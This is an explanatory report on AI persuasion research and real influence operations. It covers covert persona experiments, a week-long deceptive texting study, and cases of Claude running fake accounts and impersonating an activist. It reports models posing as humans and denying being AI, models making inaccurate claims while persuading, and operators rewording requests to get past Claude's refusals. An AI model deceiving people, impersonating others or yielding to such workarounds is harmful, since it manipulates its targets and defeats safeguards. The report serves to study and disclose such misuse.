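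**Post-training**, which shapes how a model responds after its initial training on a huge body of text, can matter more than model size. Two similarly sized versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from making the best models 100 times larger. OpenAI had not published what it changed between the versions, so nobody outside the company can identify the cause.

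Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations had almost no effect. The researchers got better results by training a second model (a "reward model") to predict how persuasive a reply would be, using 56,283 conversations and the change in opinion that followed each one. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

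An influence operation could add such a component to an open-weight model, but the method requires tens of thousands of conversations in which changes of opinion were measured, and few operators have that data. This is one reason the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the 2026 trial, doesn't allow Hackenburg and colleagues to share most of the trial's transcripts.

**Prompting**, or the instructions given to the model, is the easiest thing to change. Telling the model to present facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. The facts-and-evidence instruction also beat techniques that psychologists and campaigners had developed for human persuaders. Two of these techniques did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive: reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", which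 relies on nonjudgmental listening and shared experiences.

Instructing a model to use manipulative tactics did little to make it more persuasive in Google DeepMind's experiments on public policy. The model used at least one such tactic in 30% of its responses when instructed to and in 9% when not, but it changed opinions about equally often in both cases. People changed their minds less in conversations where the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more in those where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

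Personalization has contributed less than many people feared. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found in four studies with 1,788 people that ChatGPT's messages had significantly more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile. But in the much larger Hackenburg experiments, none of three ways of using a participant's initial opinion, stated reasons and demographic details added more than one point.

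The debate experiment with GPT-4 found no statistically significant benefit from giving the model personal information. The paper originally reported one, which seemed to be strong evidence for personalization, but *Author Correction* (2026), by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, attributes that result to a calculation error. The experiment was small, so personal information may still have helped. None of these researchers gave a model years of someone's posts and private messages, which might be more useful than a list of demographic facts.

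The density of factual claims seems to connect most of these results. A factual claim here is any checkable statement, true or false. In the 2025 experiments, conditions with more claims per conversation were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to use evidence raised its claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25. The reward model increased the number of claims most in the models whose persuasiveness it improved most. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects between conditions, and for 75% among companies' own models.

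This correlation could be misleading, since a condition that produces more claims may differ in other ways. The 2026 trial tested the explanation more directly by holding the models to the debaters' length and speed. The unrestricted models wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under the restrictions, the number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the models' lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way.

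Even this doesn't isolate the effect of the claims, because the restriction also removed everything else that comes with long, fast replies. But participants rated the restricted models about 12 points lower for strength of argument and for how much they had learned, and only 6 or 7 points lower for enjoyment and feeling understood, as one would expect if information were the main cause.

It is still unclear why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person cares about, or people might take the list's length as a sign that the case is strong. Liu and colleagues proposed instead that Claude had an advantage in their quiz because it used words of total certainty, such as "completely". The 2026 trial doesn't support this as a general explanation, since its models used fewer such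 words than the humans did and still outperformed them.

### Why more persuasive settings were less accurate

The models in the 2025 experiments were mostly accurate. An AI fact-checker with web search, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, judged 81% of the models' claims to be more accurate than not. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When models were told to use evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 points less accurate than the older version, which was less persuasive. In the most persuasive combinations, models made 22 claims per conversation instead of the usual 6 or so, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate instead of 16%.

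Most of the evidence suggests that false claims do not persuade better than true ones, even though they can be more dramatic. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims added no persuasive effect once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. Errors seem to be a side effect of making many claims. A model that has to produce 25 supporting facts in a few minutes will probably run out of solid ones and continue with weaker or invented ones, although nobody has tested this directly.

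In the 2026 trial, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up. In the quiz, by contrast, people could recognize some answers as wrong.

An influence operation therefore wouldn't need to lie to persuade people, but it would also have little reason to check its facts. A model's refusal to write falsehoods isn't much of a safeguard, because the model can still persuade with true but one-sided material. In the election experiments, models made inaccurate claims despite explicit instructions to stay truthful, and Nature Asia (2025) reports that models supporting right-wing candidates made more of them in all three countries. In a commentary quoted in Nature Asia's English summary (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know".

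### How much of the effect lasts

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand showed that talking to GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories and that the change was still there two months later. The study brought attention to the idea that a single conversation with a model could have a lasting effect. The model was arguing for the truth, against beliefs that were often badly supported.

Most of the effect on ordinary political opinions fades within months. One month after the first of the 2025 Hackenburg experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The 2026 trial has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, 2,782 of its participants rated the same policies again, typically ten months after the conversation. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too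 small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, no effect was detectable after four and a half months.

If the 9-point effect in the gambling example faded at these rates, about 3.5 points would remain after a month and a little over 1 after ten months. That would hardly matter to an operation that reached people in the last week before an election. An operation meant to shift a country's attitudes over several years would have to keep talking to the same people, and these experiments leave open whether repeated conversations add up. (Some participants had several conversations in the 2026 trial, but on different issues.)

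### Paid participants who know they are talking to an AI

The main objection to all this evidence is that real targets behave differently. The researchers paid participants for their attention, and many participants knew they were talking to an AI. These problems probably bias the results in opposite directions.

Paying participants almost certainly makes the effects look too large. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Participants may also report a change of mind to please the researchers.

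In the 2025 experiments, participants could stop after two exchanges and still get their full payment, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. Participants who changed their answers only to be polite would also be unlikely to keep their new answers ten months later. The conversations therefore do seem to change participants' minds, but the experiments can't show how many people would take part without being paid.

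The objection that participants knew about the AI is weaker, because it applies to only some of the experiments. Participants in the election experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them. Quiz participants knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. Participants in the 2026 trial weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Those in the debate experiment weren't told until it was over, although about three-quarters of those who debated GPT-4 guessed correctly.

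When participants knew they were dealing with an AI, the measured effects were probably too small, though perhaps not by much. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, earlier research has not found that labeling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. In the debates, participants who believed their opponent was an AI moved further toward its side, though they may have guessed "AI" because the arguments were good.

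Suspicion about motives seems to matter more than an AI label. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which reading a warning before a model tried to change participants' views made them harder to persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a similar result for people who saw ChatGPT as politically biased before it tried to correct their misconceptions about economics. Targets of influence operations usually get no such warning.

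But pretending to be a person can also make an agent less persuasive. People will soon doubt that an account belongs to a neighbor if it answers within a second with 300 words and half a dozen statistics. When the researchers restricted the models in the 2026 trial to human length and speed, the models seemed more human but lost their advantage over the best debaters. In a live chat, a disguised agent might therefore persuade about as well as a coached champion debater, which is still far better than an ordinary online worker. The disguise would probably reduce persuasiveness less on a forum where people write long comments and expect to wait hours for a reply.

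## Personas and relationships kept up for days or weeks

An influence operation that wants to change minds lastingly probably has to keep talking to the same people, because most of the effect of one conversation disappears within months. (There may be exceptions: *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgments that had grown two weeks later.)

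Maintaining a relationship for days or weeks requires abilities that a ten-minute conversation barely tests. The agent has to keep a consistent persona, remember earlier exchanges, earn trust, and hold back its purpose until the other person might be receptive. It can fail by drifting out of character, contradicting its own biography, or forgetting what it has been told. It can also fail by agreeing with everything the other person says, which keeps the relationship pleasant but doesn't change their opinion.

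In one small experiment, an agent posing as a person kept up relationships for a week and won more trust than human partners did. In a much larger test, a chatbot with a hidden political aim tried for eight weeks to change people's opinions and had little effect. No published test seems to have had an agent pose as a person for months to change a belief.

### Staying in character

Olejnik's experiment measured how well four small language models play a persona, but only in single replies. It used 180 discussions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Olejnik wrote eight personas, from far left to far right, each with a communication style and a tone. Each model replied in every discussion as every persona, once to the original post and once to the comment that had changed the poster's mind. This produced 11,520 replies, with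 a target length of about 300 characters.

The grading model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for style, tone and political stance, and "persona fidelity" was the average of the three scores. The four models averaged between 3.9 and 4.4, and none ever refused. Scores depended more on the persona than on the model. A right-wing persona meant to be both empathetic and sarcastic scored about half a point lower when the grader could also see the discussion, while a moderate, empathetic one scored higher.

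The personas became more partisan when they had to answer a counterargument. Olejnik measured this with a second score:

ideological adherence = 0.6 × match with the persona's stance + 0.3 × intensity + 0.1 × presence of typical partisan themes

The first two parts are scored from 1 to 5 and the last is 0 or 1, so the maximum is 4.6. The models' averages rose from 3.4–3.7 in replies to the original post to 3.9–4.1 in replies to the counterargument. Among the far-left and far-right personas, the share of replies counted as extreme rose from 42–64% to 69–85%. Some of the increase in adherence may reflect more forceful language rather than a closer match with the persona's views, because the formula gives more intense replies higher scores.

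Olejnik concludes that the components are "sufficient for durable, covert influence at scale". The experiment can't show that a persona is durable, because every reply started afresh with at most two earlier messages in view. Olejnik lists memory among the five components an automated operation needs, but the experiment didn't include it, and he acknowledges that longer threads remain untested. No person or platform tried to spot the fakes, and nobody measured whether readers' opinions changed.

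A high score on single replies is also weak evidence of how an agent will perform over a long relationship. If 99% of its messages are consistent with its biography and errors occur independently, the chance of sending 200 messages without a contradiction is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. There is some reason to expect errors. Olejnik cites a 2024 study by Kovač and colleagues in which most models expressed personal values less stably than people do, particularly when they played a range of characters.

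*Weaponising AI* (Olejnik, 2026) goes further and describes identities that "persist across platforms and election cycles", but it includes no new test of this.

### The covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-written personas on the forum that supplied Olejnik's discussions. Their accounts argued against users' stated views without disclosing that models had written the posts. The researchers described the method and first results in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

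Their software filtered out posts that required knowledge of recent events, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply. The first kind drew only on the post. The second also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments. The third came from a model trained on comments that had succeeded on the forum. For each post, the software generated 16 drafts and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament.

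The measure of success was the "delta", a mark that a poster awards to a comment that changed their view.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | Plausible range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models with personal information | 18% | 13–25% |
| Models with only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Model trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The models with personal information would have ranked in the 98th percentile even among experienced users who had already earned at least 30 deltas, so careless human comments don't fully explain the models' lead. But a delta comes from someone who asked to hear the other side, and it doesn't measure how far that person's view moved or for how long. The researchers also excluded posts that later disappeared from the forum, which reduced their sample from 1,061 posts to 478 and may have skewed the rates in either direction.

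The accounts in the Reddit experiment posted over four months but did not form relationships of that length. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a total of 1,783 comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) counted 1,532 comments in the smaller archive that the forum's moderators later released. These came from 33 of the experiment's 34 accounts and were spread over 1,515 threads. The accounts therefore left about one comment per thread and hardly ever continued a conversation. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience. An identity used in only one argument is much easier to maintain than one that a regular correspondent can question.

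The experiment isn't evidence that agents can operate unattended, either. In Olejnik's terms, it used an operator-in-the-loop system. The researchers said they had written none of the comments but had checked every one for harmful content, and they called the accounts "semi-automated". They didn't report how many drafts they blocked, so we can't tell what the accounts would have posted without this check. They had also chosen the forum, the rules for selecting posts and the three methods in advance, so the models didn't have to devise or repair a strategy.

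According to the draft, users never suggested that AI had written the comments. The researchers took this as a hint that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. But Reddit had removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service before the moderators told the forum about the experiment.

Neither the forum's users nor its moderators had consented to the experiment. In *META* (2025), the moderators, writing as the CMV Mod Team, said they would have refused. They listed accounts that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They also objected that the researchers had switched from values-based arguments to personalized ones without consulting the university's ethics commission again. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire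 for ethics concerns* (2025), called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

The university formally warned the lead researcher but defended the project's value and described the risks as minimal. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow Reddit's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. 404 Media also found that the instructions for profiling users falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish.

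### A week of texting with an agent

The best evidence on longer deception comes from research on fraud. In a "romance-baiting" scam, workers spend weeks or months befriending a stranger online before steering them toward a fake investment. The stages resemble those of an influence operation that builds a relationship before introducing its message.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, asked 22 people to text with two partners every day for a week. The participants believed both partners were human. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was an agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both followed a daily agenda based on scammers' playbooks but kept the relationship platonic. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

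The agent's memory was fairly simple. Each morning, the harness assembled a new prompt from the persona's backstory, the day's agenda, a summary of every earlier day and the last 20 messages. The model had no access to older details that the summaries left out. The agent made glaring mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name or introducing itself a second time. Participants readily accepted excuses like "Sorry, I am so forgetful today", but these would probably become less convincing after several months.

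Gressel and colleagues also had to deal with the opposite of drift, because models tend to be too consistent and logical to pass for a person. Participants who briefly doubted the agent usually did so because it knew so much, and nearly all of them decided that it was human after all. In a separate test, the researchers instructed models from three companies to stay in character, then asked them direct questions such as "Are you a bot?" None admitted to being an AI in any of 300 attempts.

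Participants reported significantly more trust in the agent than in the human partner, and 46% (ten of 22) installed the app the agent recommended, compared with 18% (four) for the human. The two partners recommended different apps, a productivity app for the agent and a puzzle game for the human, so some participants may have preferred one app to the other. The human partners were also less experienced than real scammers and had less at stake. Because participants rated their trust only at the end, the experiment can't show whether trust grew from day to day or formed in the first conversation.

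The agent seems to have won people over mainly by being attentive. Participants described it as a good listener who was always positive, and they sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. That positivity could be a weakness in an influence operation, because someone who hears only agreement has no reason to reconsider. Models affirm what users have done far more often than people do, according to research by Cheng and colleagues that Jaidka and Ahmed cite. Instructions can overcome this tendency, at least in a single comment. Some disagreement or correction appeared in 93% of the Zurich comments, as the forum's rules for direct replies require.

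Gressel and colleagues found no scam operation that had handed whole relationships to agents. They interviewed 145 insiders, mostly trafficking survivors who had been forced to work in scam compounds. All 34 whom they asked about AI from late 2024 onward used ChatGPT daily to polish messages, translate them or draft replies, which workers then copied into the chat. Insiders said the main obstacle to automating the whole trust-building stage was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. That may have changed since the interviews ended in 2025.

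### Attachment over several weeks

Longer trials have studied people who know they are talking to a chatbot, so the trials can't measure deception. They do show what kind of bond a model can form in a month and how much memory contributes to it.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,028 British adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that expressed emotions and sought a relationship. Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones raised participants' sense of being understood by 10 points on a 100-point scale and their sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points. Moderate warmth worked best,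 and the warmest version put some people off.

At the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth only 4 points more. They also felt less understood as the month went on, even as they became sadder about parting from the model. An operation that relied on charm would therefore have to deal with its novelty wearing off.

Kirk and colleagues also randomly gave some participants a model that could draw on their earlier chats. Participants noticed, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without access. Memory made no difference to how engaging they found the model and little difference to most measures of attachment, though it made the model seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points. Warmth may partly substitute for memory, since participants thought the warm versions were more personalized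 even when the model had no access to earlier chats.

This result probably understates how much memory matters to a disguised agent. People expect a chatbot to forget what they tell it, so they aren't suspicious when it does. But if an invented friend forgets a death in the target's family, the target may wonder who is really writing.

Evidence on emotional reliance is harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialized less. These are correlations, and people who were already becoming lonelier may have used the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Trials with a comparison group had mixed results on loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce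 Loneliness* (2024) found that chatbot users were less lonely than a control group on four days out of seven, while *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no significant difference over three weeks between people who used a chatbot and people who played word games.

Someone can depend on a chatbot emotionally without adopting its politics. The closest these trials come to showing a change of belief is in the Kirk trial, where participants were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious after a month with a warm version of the model. This effect did not appear after a single conversation. Repeated contact can apparently shift some beliefs that one conversation doesn't, though the model's displays of emotion were directly relevant to this belief.

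### A hidden purpose over eight weeks

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports the most direct test of a chatbot that hides its purpose until people have had time to trust it. The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 people, who used it normally for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants, chosen at random, got a version with secret instructions to argue against their position on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. The rest kept the ordinary chatbot. The altered version was told to argue only when the subject could come up without arousing suspicion, for example in a conversation about the economy.

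Eight weeks of covert persuasion through hints moved the average opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a statistically significant but tiny effect. At the end of the study, some users of the ordinary chatbot had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved their average opinion about ten times as much, by 0.36 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30 points, these shifts would be about 1 point and 11 points.

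The chatbot seems to have had few opportunities to discuss basic income, since people's everyday requests rarely touched on it. This is a serious problem for any agent that has to wait for the right moment, because that moment may never come, and an agent that raises the subject itself is easier to recognize as an advocate.

An agent posing as a member of a political group would have many more chances to persuade people than a general-purpose assistant. But it would start without the trust that people may place in a tool they use every day, and it would have to keep up a false identity. The small effect on basic income therefore doesn't show how well such an agent would do. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset which covers 770 Italian adults over four rounds of persuasive conversations with AI, may help show whether the effects of repeated arguments accumulate, but it doesn't reproduce a friendship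 formed under a false identity.

### What an ethical test could measure

Each of the main studies lacks at least one element of a long, covert attempt to change a belief.

| Study | Contact with each person | AI posed as a person | Hidden aim | Main outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Can AI Change Your View?* | Usually one comment | Yes | Yes | Deltas |
| Gressel and colleagues | 7 days | Yes | Yes | Trust and installing an app |
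| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | No | No | Attachment |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | No | No | Loneliness and dependence |
| *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* | 12 weeks, 8 with the hidden aim | No | Yes | Opinion on basic income |

The evidence does not include a case of an agent posing as a person for months and deliberately changing a belief that its target never knew was at issue. Anthropic's Tier 2 includes manipulation of roughly this kind.

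Researchers can't ethically try this on unsuspecting people, but they could approximate it with volunteers. Several hundred adults could join a six-month pen-pal study after agreeing that some partners might be AI and that some might have an aim they would reveal only at the end. The researchers would randomly assign each volunteer to an agent with a hidden aim, an agent without one, or a person with the same hidden aim. The aim could concern a harmless question, such as whether a town should spend money on a library or a swimming pool. Monthly surveys would include that question among many others, and a final survey three months after the last message would measure how much of any change remained.

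The same study could measure persona consistency directly. Volunteers' messages would naturally refer to things the agent had said months earlier, and researchers could count the agent's contradictions, note when the first one occurred and check whether the volunteer noticed. They could also log every repair a person made to the agent. They could start with the safeguards used by Gressel and colleagues, who had an ethics board approve the deception in advance, screened participants for distress, reviewed the chats twice a day, set rules for stopping and told everyone the truth afterward.

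Volunteers who know that a partner may be an AI with an agenda would be more suspicious than real targets, so the study would probably underestimate the change in opinion. It would also overestimate how long the relationships last, because volunteers would feel committed to the study. The researchers could partly correct for this by paying everyone in full after the first month and counting how many people kept writing.

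## Agents that run accounts, posts and replies in real operations

In real operations, AI models have decided which posts fake accounts should like, chatted with an activist's contacts under the activist's name, and filled dozens of invented news sites with articles. The evidence comes from AI developers, social media companies and US officials. Most cases reach level 3 at most, because people chose the targets and the model carried out the work. Officials say agents did nearly everything in the most recent cases, reported in September 2026, but the public evidence doesn't show how much people directed them.

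### Claude as the operator of 100 accounts

The first well-documented case is a commercial service that pushed political messages for paying clients in several countries. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes how the service ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook, each with a persona that had its own political alignment. Claude decided whether a given persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts, in line with the client's aims. It also wrote the comments in the appropriate language, wrote prompts for image generators and judged the resulting images.

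Before this, operators had mostly used language models to produce text. In this case, Claude also made the small, routine decisions that junior staff at a troll farm make.

People still made the larger decisions. The clients' interests determined which narratives the accounts promoted, and the operator set up the system. Anthropic calls this use semi-autonomous. The company doesn't say who opened the accounts or how often the operator overruled Claude. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but no post went viral. The operator seems to have preferred long-term engagement through politically moderate personas.

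### From writing aid to automatic pipeline

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine more influence operations. The operators included governments, state media, private firms and an opposition movement in exile. Anthropic chose cases that were notable or new, so they aren't a sample of typical misuse. They may also understate what an operator could now do, because none used the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic cannot observe an operation once it goes live, so it is a better source on who planned and wrote the material than on who ran the accounts.

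The Kenyan case involved the least automation. One person supplied a topic, talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into batches of 50 tweets that looked like spontaneous comments by ordinary Kenyans. In several sessions, the batch came with a button for copying all the posts at once, which suggests someone pasted them by hand. The same person also advertised retail brands this way.

Four other people used Claude as a sub-editor for Russian state media. One used it to turn Moldovan news and polling data into Russian-language articles, and another used it to prepare captions and voiceover scripts for live television. The newsrooms already had human editors and an audience, so Claude mainly let each staff member produce more.

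A person in Bangladesh automated much more of the work. The operation spread invented news that favored the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising. One program prompted Claude to write the same batch each time: 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image prompts. After the material was made into videos, a second program scheduled them for YouTube at least a month ahead. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches.

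According to Anthropic, this operation ran "with minimal human oversight" once the person had set it up. It needed little oversight because the software had almost nothing to decide. The Internet Research Agency's automated link posts also ran without supervision, for the same reason. Anthropic describes no step at which the Bangladeshi software used viewers' reactions to change the next batch. The operation is therefore poor evidence that an agent could manage a campaign.

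LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran a similar but larger operation with about 70 invented news sites, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts that posted comments. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Claude wrote some from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. The network's political positions changed depending on who was paying.

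In September 2025, the agency's sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. A single publishing schedule could explain this. Anthropic doesn't say what software, if any, controlled the commenting accounts.

### When the model builds the machinery

Claude can also write software that runs the accounts. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold access to an election manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia. The company used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build dashboards for about 1,000 fake X accounts. The platform combined census data with millions of voter records to target people in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Customers could set how many artificial views a politician's account should receive, and Anthropic saw one request for a million views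 for the prime minister.

A program with a setting like this can operate a thousand accounts without making any political judgments. Anthropic says Claude helped build and run the network, but doesn't separate the model's decisions from those of ordinary code. The case is good evidence that a model can do much of the infrastructure work, the subject of Anthropic's Tier 1, but weaker evidence that an agent was in charge of the accounts from day to day.

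### Agents with long-term memory

The clearest use of an agent among the nine cases was by people linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, who shared an agent platform that ran on Claude. Each workspace kept memory files containing approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts, so the agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. An automated pipeline also ran networks of Instagram accounts and coordinated their posting schedules.

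One user had the agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and told it that it was now the activist. The agent then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realize an AI was involved. The operators used about 52,000 archived messages from the conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people. The impersonating accounts also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

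This case is probably the closest real counterpart to the long deception that researchers can't ethically test. Anthropic doesn't report how long each conversation lasted, how often the agent made a mistake, or whether anyone changed their mind, so the main questions remain open. The agent also took over an existing relationship, which gave it trust that a stranger would have had to earn, although old acquaintances might have noticed a wrong detail sooner.

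People kept a lot of control over the MEK operation. A committee approved content, and "content correctors" passed material to managers. The users also revised the memory files over time. A committee could hardly have approved every reply in a live chat, and it isn't clear who, if anyone, watched those conversations.

A second operation used memory for one long-running mission. Its operator, whom Anthropic links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, maintained an AI persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform. In hundreds of sessions, a doctrine file gave Claude the same goal of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, around the world. Claude wrote intelligence briefs, reports for a fake human rights organization, testimony for a session of the UN Human Rights Council, and profiles of 18 members of the European Parliament. The operator also paid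 for a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts to spread the content, but it is unknown how much of their posting was automatic.

Memory files let people direct an operation with fewer instructions. The Internet Research Agency's managers had to issue new ones every day, whereas an operator can write a doctrine file once and have it shape every later session. Files can also replace some coordination between people. Anthropic notes that people who produced content from a shared setup didn't need to know one another.

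### Models that plan and manage while people distribute

Some operators automated planning before routine work. People at three Iranian state propaganda institutions had Claude write campaign plans, doctrine manuals, persona systems and databases of targets. Distribution still depended heavily on people. One of the institutions ran a "content factory" in which dozens of activists repackaged reports by the security services and spread them through more than 100 channels.

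In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to manage the staff of a pro-Russian radio station. The model wrote employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, created a rubric for scoring staff articles, and then recommended which employees to keep or fire. The reviewers in St. Petersburg used to do this kind of work. Here the model did part of the reviewing, and human staff did some of the writing.

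Neither case shows a model choosing a strategy. A manual or a recommendation has no effect until someone acts on it, and in Bangui the operator supplied the topics and talking points. The radio station reached the fourth of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts, because it broadcast daily on FM and local news outlets repeated its content. The other operations that Anthropic rated were in categories one to three.

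Claude sometimes refused requests, and the operators had to work around the refusals. The operator in Bangui wanted to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. After Claude declined, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. In the Malaysian case, Claude recognized one dossier as material for political defamation, and the operator negotiated milder wording and continued. The operators had to give this extra direction only because Claude resisted. An operator using an open-weight model that no longer refuses could skip this step, so a similar operation with such a model may need less human work than these cases suggest.

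Hackers have gone further than propagandists in letting agents act on their own. The same report describes groups of agents that attacked several victims in parallel for hours or days with minimal human input. None of the nine influence cases shows agents making decisions across a whole campaign with so little human input. A likely reason is that an agent learns at once whether a stolen password works, but gets no comparable signal when it changes someone's mind.

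### The networks that Meta removed

AI is now a normal part of influence operations on Facebook and Instagram. Meta identified some form of generative AI use in every network of coordinated inauthentic behavior described in its *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026). The company considers this a clear change from a year earlier.

"Some form" covers a wide range of uses. An Iranian network targeting several African countries used AI to make polished graphics. Another Iranian network, which posed as local news outlets in Azerbaijan, made videos with AI-generated characters but kept separate operators for its different brands. A third network, which targeted France and several African countries, had links to foreign freelancers who were probably working for Russians. We therefore can't tell much about whether an agent runs a network's accounts from the use of AI in its posts. Meta wrote in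 the same report that it had not yet seen hackers, scammers or propagandists deploy agentic AI "extensively at scale".

Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, four Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts run by a commercial network based in Israel. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, and about 32,500 followed at least one of the Pages. The operators spent about $100 on advertising. Meta thinks they worked for several clients, because the network used the same methods to promote unrelated causes in France, Britain, Australia, Iran, Angola and elsewhere.

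The network had two layers, which its operators called "Mother-Child". The main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organizations and activists. The operators surrounded these with clusters of automated fake accounts connected to a commercial AI platform, which produced large numbers of comments that fit the posts they appeared under. The comments made the main accounts look popular, so that Meta's systems would show their posts to more people.

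This job was easier than the one Claude did for the influence service in 2025, because the fake accounts mostly commented on posts by their own network, where a comment has to look plausible but doesn't have to persuade anyone. A small cluster also posted in local groups and commented on Facebook about the New York mayoral campaign. We can't attribute the 248,000 followers to the automated comments, because Meta doesn't estimate how many people would have followed the main accounts anyway, or how many of the followers were real.

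Meta sees networks like this one as a sign that AI is becoming part of automated systems that work with "minimal human intervention per unit of output". People can do very little work per unit of output and still direct the operation. If two people spend a combined 80 hours a week on a network that posts 100,000 comments a week, they spend less than three seconds per comment, yet they may choose every target and every message. In September, a news report quoted Meta's sentence without "per unit of output", which made a statement about labor sound like one about autonomy.

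### Campaigns built on Chinese open-weight models

On September 18, 2026, The New York Times reported the strongest claims so far about agents in real operations. Its investigation covered campaigns from Iran and China, which investigators traced to state-backed groups, and two campaigns by private Israeli companies. The operators downloaded Chinese open-weight models and built agents on them. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts about politics and current events, and coordinated their messages.

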